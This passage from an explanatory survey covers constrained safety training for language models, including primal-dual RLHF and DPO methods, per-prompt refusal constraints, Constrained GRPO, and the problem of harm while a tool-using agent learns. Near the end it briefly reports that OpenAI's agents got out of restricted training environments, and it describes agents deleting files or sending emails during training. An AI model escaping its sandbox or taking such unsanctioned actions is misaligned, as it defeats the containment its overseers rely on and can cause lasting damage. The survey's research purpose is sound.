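Other papers adapt the idea in different ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates a multiplier for a model with fixed parameters and uses it to choose the best of several sampled answers. In the paper's tests, this did better than the other methods that don't retrain the model and came close to those that do. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, but uses it to solve the constrained problem. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps a changing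 multiplier but avoids training separate reward and cost models, which saves memory. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the risk that the last policy may be worse than the average, a problem it describes as previously unsolved for language models.

### Limits for individual prompts

A limit on average harm allows a chatbot to be very safe on most prompts and dangerous on a few. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead sets a constraint for every training example. In its safety task, the model must stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on ordinary requests and meet a separate requirement to refuse each harmful one. This restores the kind of per-prompt requirement that Dai and colleagues replaced with an average, but only for prompts in the training set.

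Tuning a safe chatbot for a new task can weaken its refusals, even if the new examples are harmless. To limit this, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, take 5,000 prompts with safe answers and measure how far each answer's log-probability falls during tuning. This fall, Δ, should be no more than 0.1, with exceptions for at most 5% of these prompts. A fall of 0.1 makes the safe answer about 10% less likely.

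Counting examples above a threshold gives the algorithm no gradient to follow, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1)\big) \;\le\; 0.05$$

With these settings, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) equals 10Δ, so the constraint limits the average fall to 0.005, counting any improvement as zero. Despite the paper's title, this is still a limit on an average, though a much stricter one than usual because improvements on some prompts can't offset deterioration on others. It guarantees the 5% limit, but it can also rule out acceptable models. If 1% of the safe answers have a fall of 1 and the rest are unchanged, the average is 0.01, twice what the constraint allows.

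At each step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary update would break the constraint. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this:

$$\text{update} = -\nabla L - \lambda\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla g^\top \nabla L + \kappa\, g}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert^2}\right)$$

L is the error on the new task, g is the amount by which the constraint is exceeded, and κ sets how quickly the algorithm has to correct a violation. The formula is almost the same as the one in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, except that it corrects a change to the model instead of a robot's action.

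Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on sentiment, news topics and school mathematics, and made half of the training examples harmful. They report that their method consistently outperformed seven earlier defences. They copied the settings for those defences from the original papers where possible, so the comparison doesn't include a fixed weight retuned for these tasks.

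### What happens while the model is learning

The claim about safety during training matters much less for a chatbot that trains in a closed system than for a robot. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts before Safe RLHF, so it must have produced a lot of harmful text early in training. But software scored that text, and no user had to read it. The annotators were the most exposed because they had to read harmful answers to label them. Dai and colleagues say they held regular in-person meetings to support the annotators' mental health.

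An agent with live tools can do damage during training that no later update will undo, for example by sending emails, deleting files or running code on other people's servers. The delivery robot needed an accident to discover the danger, but a language model's training text already includes accounts of deleted databases and stolen passwords. The model may therefore avoid some harmful actions before it has ever received a penalty, though nothing guarantees that it will.

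Research on constrained training for agents with tools seems scarce. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use to train models to reason step by step. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel the multiplier λ. Suppose all the answers in a group earn the same reward but some are harmful. If the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward before standardising, a multiplier of 10 has the same effect as one of 0.1. The paper therefore standardises the reward and the cost separately before combining them.

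This makes the multiplier work properly, but it still rises only after the model has exceeded the limit. The guarantees in the two primal-dual papers of 2025 and 2026 apply to the model that training produces or converges to, and don't limit harm during training. Entesari and Fazlyab come closest to limiting it, because they try to keep every update within the constraint. But their guarantee assumes exact measurements, and they acknowledge that estimates from small batches can cause violations. They also measure how likely the model is to give stored safe answers, not what an agent does with its tools.

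None of these methods bounds the harmful actions of a language-model agent while it learns with live tools. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) presents a method that keeps a language model's secondary objectives above chosen thresholds. Agnihotri also writes that satisfying safety constraints during learning "remains largely unresolved" in reinforcement learning generally.

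Even a method that always kept average harm within a limit would permit some harmful actions. For actions that must never happen, a developer needs something more like a shield, such as a permission system that blocks certain commands or an isolated environment where the actions can do no damage. These safeguards can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had got out of restricted training environments.

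Leading developers have not disclosed whether they use constrained objectives for any of this. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, as an example of an approach where people must adjust the weights between reward and cost by hand. But that is weak evidence about how Meta trains its models now, and it isn't evidence about other companies.
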